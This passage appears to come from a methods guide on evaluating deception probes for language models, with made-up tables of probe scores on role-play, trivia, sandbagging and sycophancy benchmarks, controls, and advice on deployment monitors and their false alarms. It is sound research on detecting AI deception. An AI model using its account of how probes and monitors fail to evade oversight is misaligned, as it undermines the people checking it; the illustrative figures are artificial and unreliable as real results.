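Imagine a study that uses five prompt pairs to build deception probes for models A, B and C and tests them on four benchmarks. The pairs share no texts, the models all read the same test answers, and the researchers chose one layer per model on separate data. The main table contains all 60 AUROCs. In each cell, the scores are for models A, B and C in that order. (All results in this example are made up.)

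| Prompt pair | Role-play | Trivia | Sandbagging | Sycophancy | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95, 0.88, 0.81 | 0.89, 0.79, 0.81 | 0.77, 0.72, 0.70 | 0.79, 0.69, 0.68 | 0.85, 0.77, 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.81, 0.87, 0.84 | 0.82, 0.85, 0.79 | 0.70, 0.78, 0.80 | 0.67, 0.70, 0.61 | 0.75, 0.80, 0.76 |
| 3 | 0.90, 0.82, 0.80 | 0.84, 0.73, 0.80 | 0.77, 0.71, 0.74 | 0.73, 0.62, 0.66 | 0.81, 0.72, 0.75 |
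| 4 | 0.81, 0.84, 0.84 | 0.81, 0.81, 0.78 | 0.65, 0.70, 0.75 | 0.69, 0.69, 0.63 | 0.74, 0.76, 0.75 |
| 5 | 0.83, 0.84, 0.76 | 0.79, 0.77, 0.72 | 0.71, 0.74, 0.71 | 0.67, 0.65, 0.57 | 0.75, 0.75, 0.69 |

The overall means are 0.78, 0.76 and 0.74. Model A leads model C by 0.04 on average, but this lead ranges from −0.01 to +0.10 across the prompt pairs.

A study should report each interval with its resampling unit, which is whatever the researchers treat as one independent observation. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (Krishnamachari, 2026) gives the example of a million packet delays from one simulation run, which are a single independent observation of the experimental conditions. In the imagined study, several answers may come from one scenario, so the researchers resample whole scenarios. Suppose this gives an interval of 0.02 to 0.06 for A's lead over C. That interval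 covers new scenarios but keeps the five prompt pairs fixed. Treating A's leads on the five pairs as a sample gives a 95% interval of −0.02 to +0.10. The report should include both intervals, because only the wider one can be used for claims about other prompt pairs.

For each control draw, the researchers rebuild all 15 probes with shuffled labels and average their scores on each benchmark. As another control, they train a classifier on word counts and test it on held-out scenarios.

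| Benchmark | Probes, mean | Control probes, mean (SD) | Word counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role-play | 0.84 | 0.50 (0.09) | 0.97 |
| Trivia | 0.80 | 0.50 (0.04) | 0.58 |
| Sandbagging | 0.73 | 0.51 (0.05) | 0.61 |
| Sycophancy | 0.67 | 0.49 (0.10) | 0.60 |

The probes score highest on the role-play benchmark, but this is weak evidence because word counts almost solve it. On sycophancy, the probes score less than two standard deviations above their controls. The results on trivia and sandbagging are the most convincing.

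**Variance shares.** These are shares of the total sum of squares for the 60 scores.

| Source | Share |
|---|---|
| Benchmark | 69% |
| Model × prompt pair | 11% |
| Prompt pair | 6% |
| Model | 4% |
| Model × benchmark | 4% |
| Benchmark × prompt pair | 3% |
| Residual | 3% |

The benchmark's large share of the variance mostly reflects differences in difficulty, which don't affect the ranking of the models. The interaction between model and prompt pair does affect the ranking, and its share is larger than the model's own. The generalizability coefficient for this design is about 0.13. Even with unlimited prompt pairs, it would reach only 0.32, because the ranking also depends on the four benchmarks. Three models are too few to estimate either figure precisely.

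**Claims.** The researchers can write: "On the trivia and sandbagging benchmarks, our probes separated answers labelled honest from answers labelled deceptive better than the control probes and word counts did. The order of the models changed with the prompt pair, so we do not rank them." These results do not support the claim that model A represents deception more clearly than model C.

**Methods and files.** The report should also describe the rule for choosing layers, token aggregation, treatment of start markers, truncation, line endings, number format and classifier settings. Releasing the prompt texts and the score of every test answer lets others check the analysis. Noël could reanalyse the two studies of evaluation awareness and model size only because both teams had released such files.

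### Cost

Extra prompt pairs can add relatively little computation because the test activations do not change. Suppose each pair uses 200 statements under two instructions, and the four benchmarks have 500 answers each. With one prompt pair, a model processes 400 training texts and 2,000 test texts. With five pairs, it processes 2,000 of each. The total rises by two thirds, from 2,400 to 4,000 runs per model, or 12,000 runs for the three models.

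Li and colleagues ran about 2,900 steps through a model with 7 billion parameters in 75 minutes on one GPU. At that speed, 12,000 runs would take a little over five hours. Noël's main experiments on ten models, each with at most 7 billion parameters, took about six GPU-hours. A model with 70 billion parameters needs roughly ten times as much computation per token as one with 7 billion, and more memory. Having the models write their own test answers also takes more computation than having them read existing ones.

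The larger expense is often writing matched texts for the controls, labelling the answers and checking that the labels mean the same thing on every benchmark. A team comparing models on a fixed budget should therefore usually add prompt pairs before adding thousands of similar test texts.

### Monitors for one model and setting

Someone who wants to monitor one model in one product may object that most of this is unnecessary. They will use only one prompt pair, so they don't need to know how the model would rank with another. Liang and colleagues support part of this objection by distinguishing a probe's practical benefit from the interpretation of its features. A fair test on held-out data is enough to establish the benefit. A monitor can even rely on a shortcut, as long as it stays reliable in use.

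Such a monitor needs different evidence. Most important are its detection and false alarm rates on texts from the setting where it will be used, at the threshold it will use there. Estimating a low false alarm rate takes many ordinary texts. If 30 of 3,000 set off the monitor, the 95% confidence interval for the rate is about 0.7% to 1.4%. If 1 of 100 does, the interval runs from almost zero to more than 5%. If the team chose the prompt pair, layer or threshold using results on texts from that setting, it needs new texts for the final test.

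Controls remain useful because they can reveal errors that an ordinary local sample misses. For example, the injection probe of Li and colleagues also gave high scores to harmless banners, so it could raise constant false alarms on a website that starts to show cookie notices or advertisements. Local validation applies only to the version the team tested. After an update to the model or its chat template, the team has to measure the error rates again and may have to rebuild the probe.
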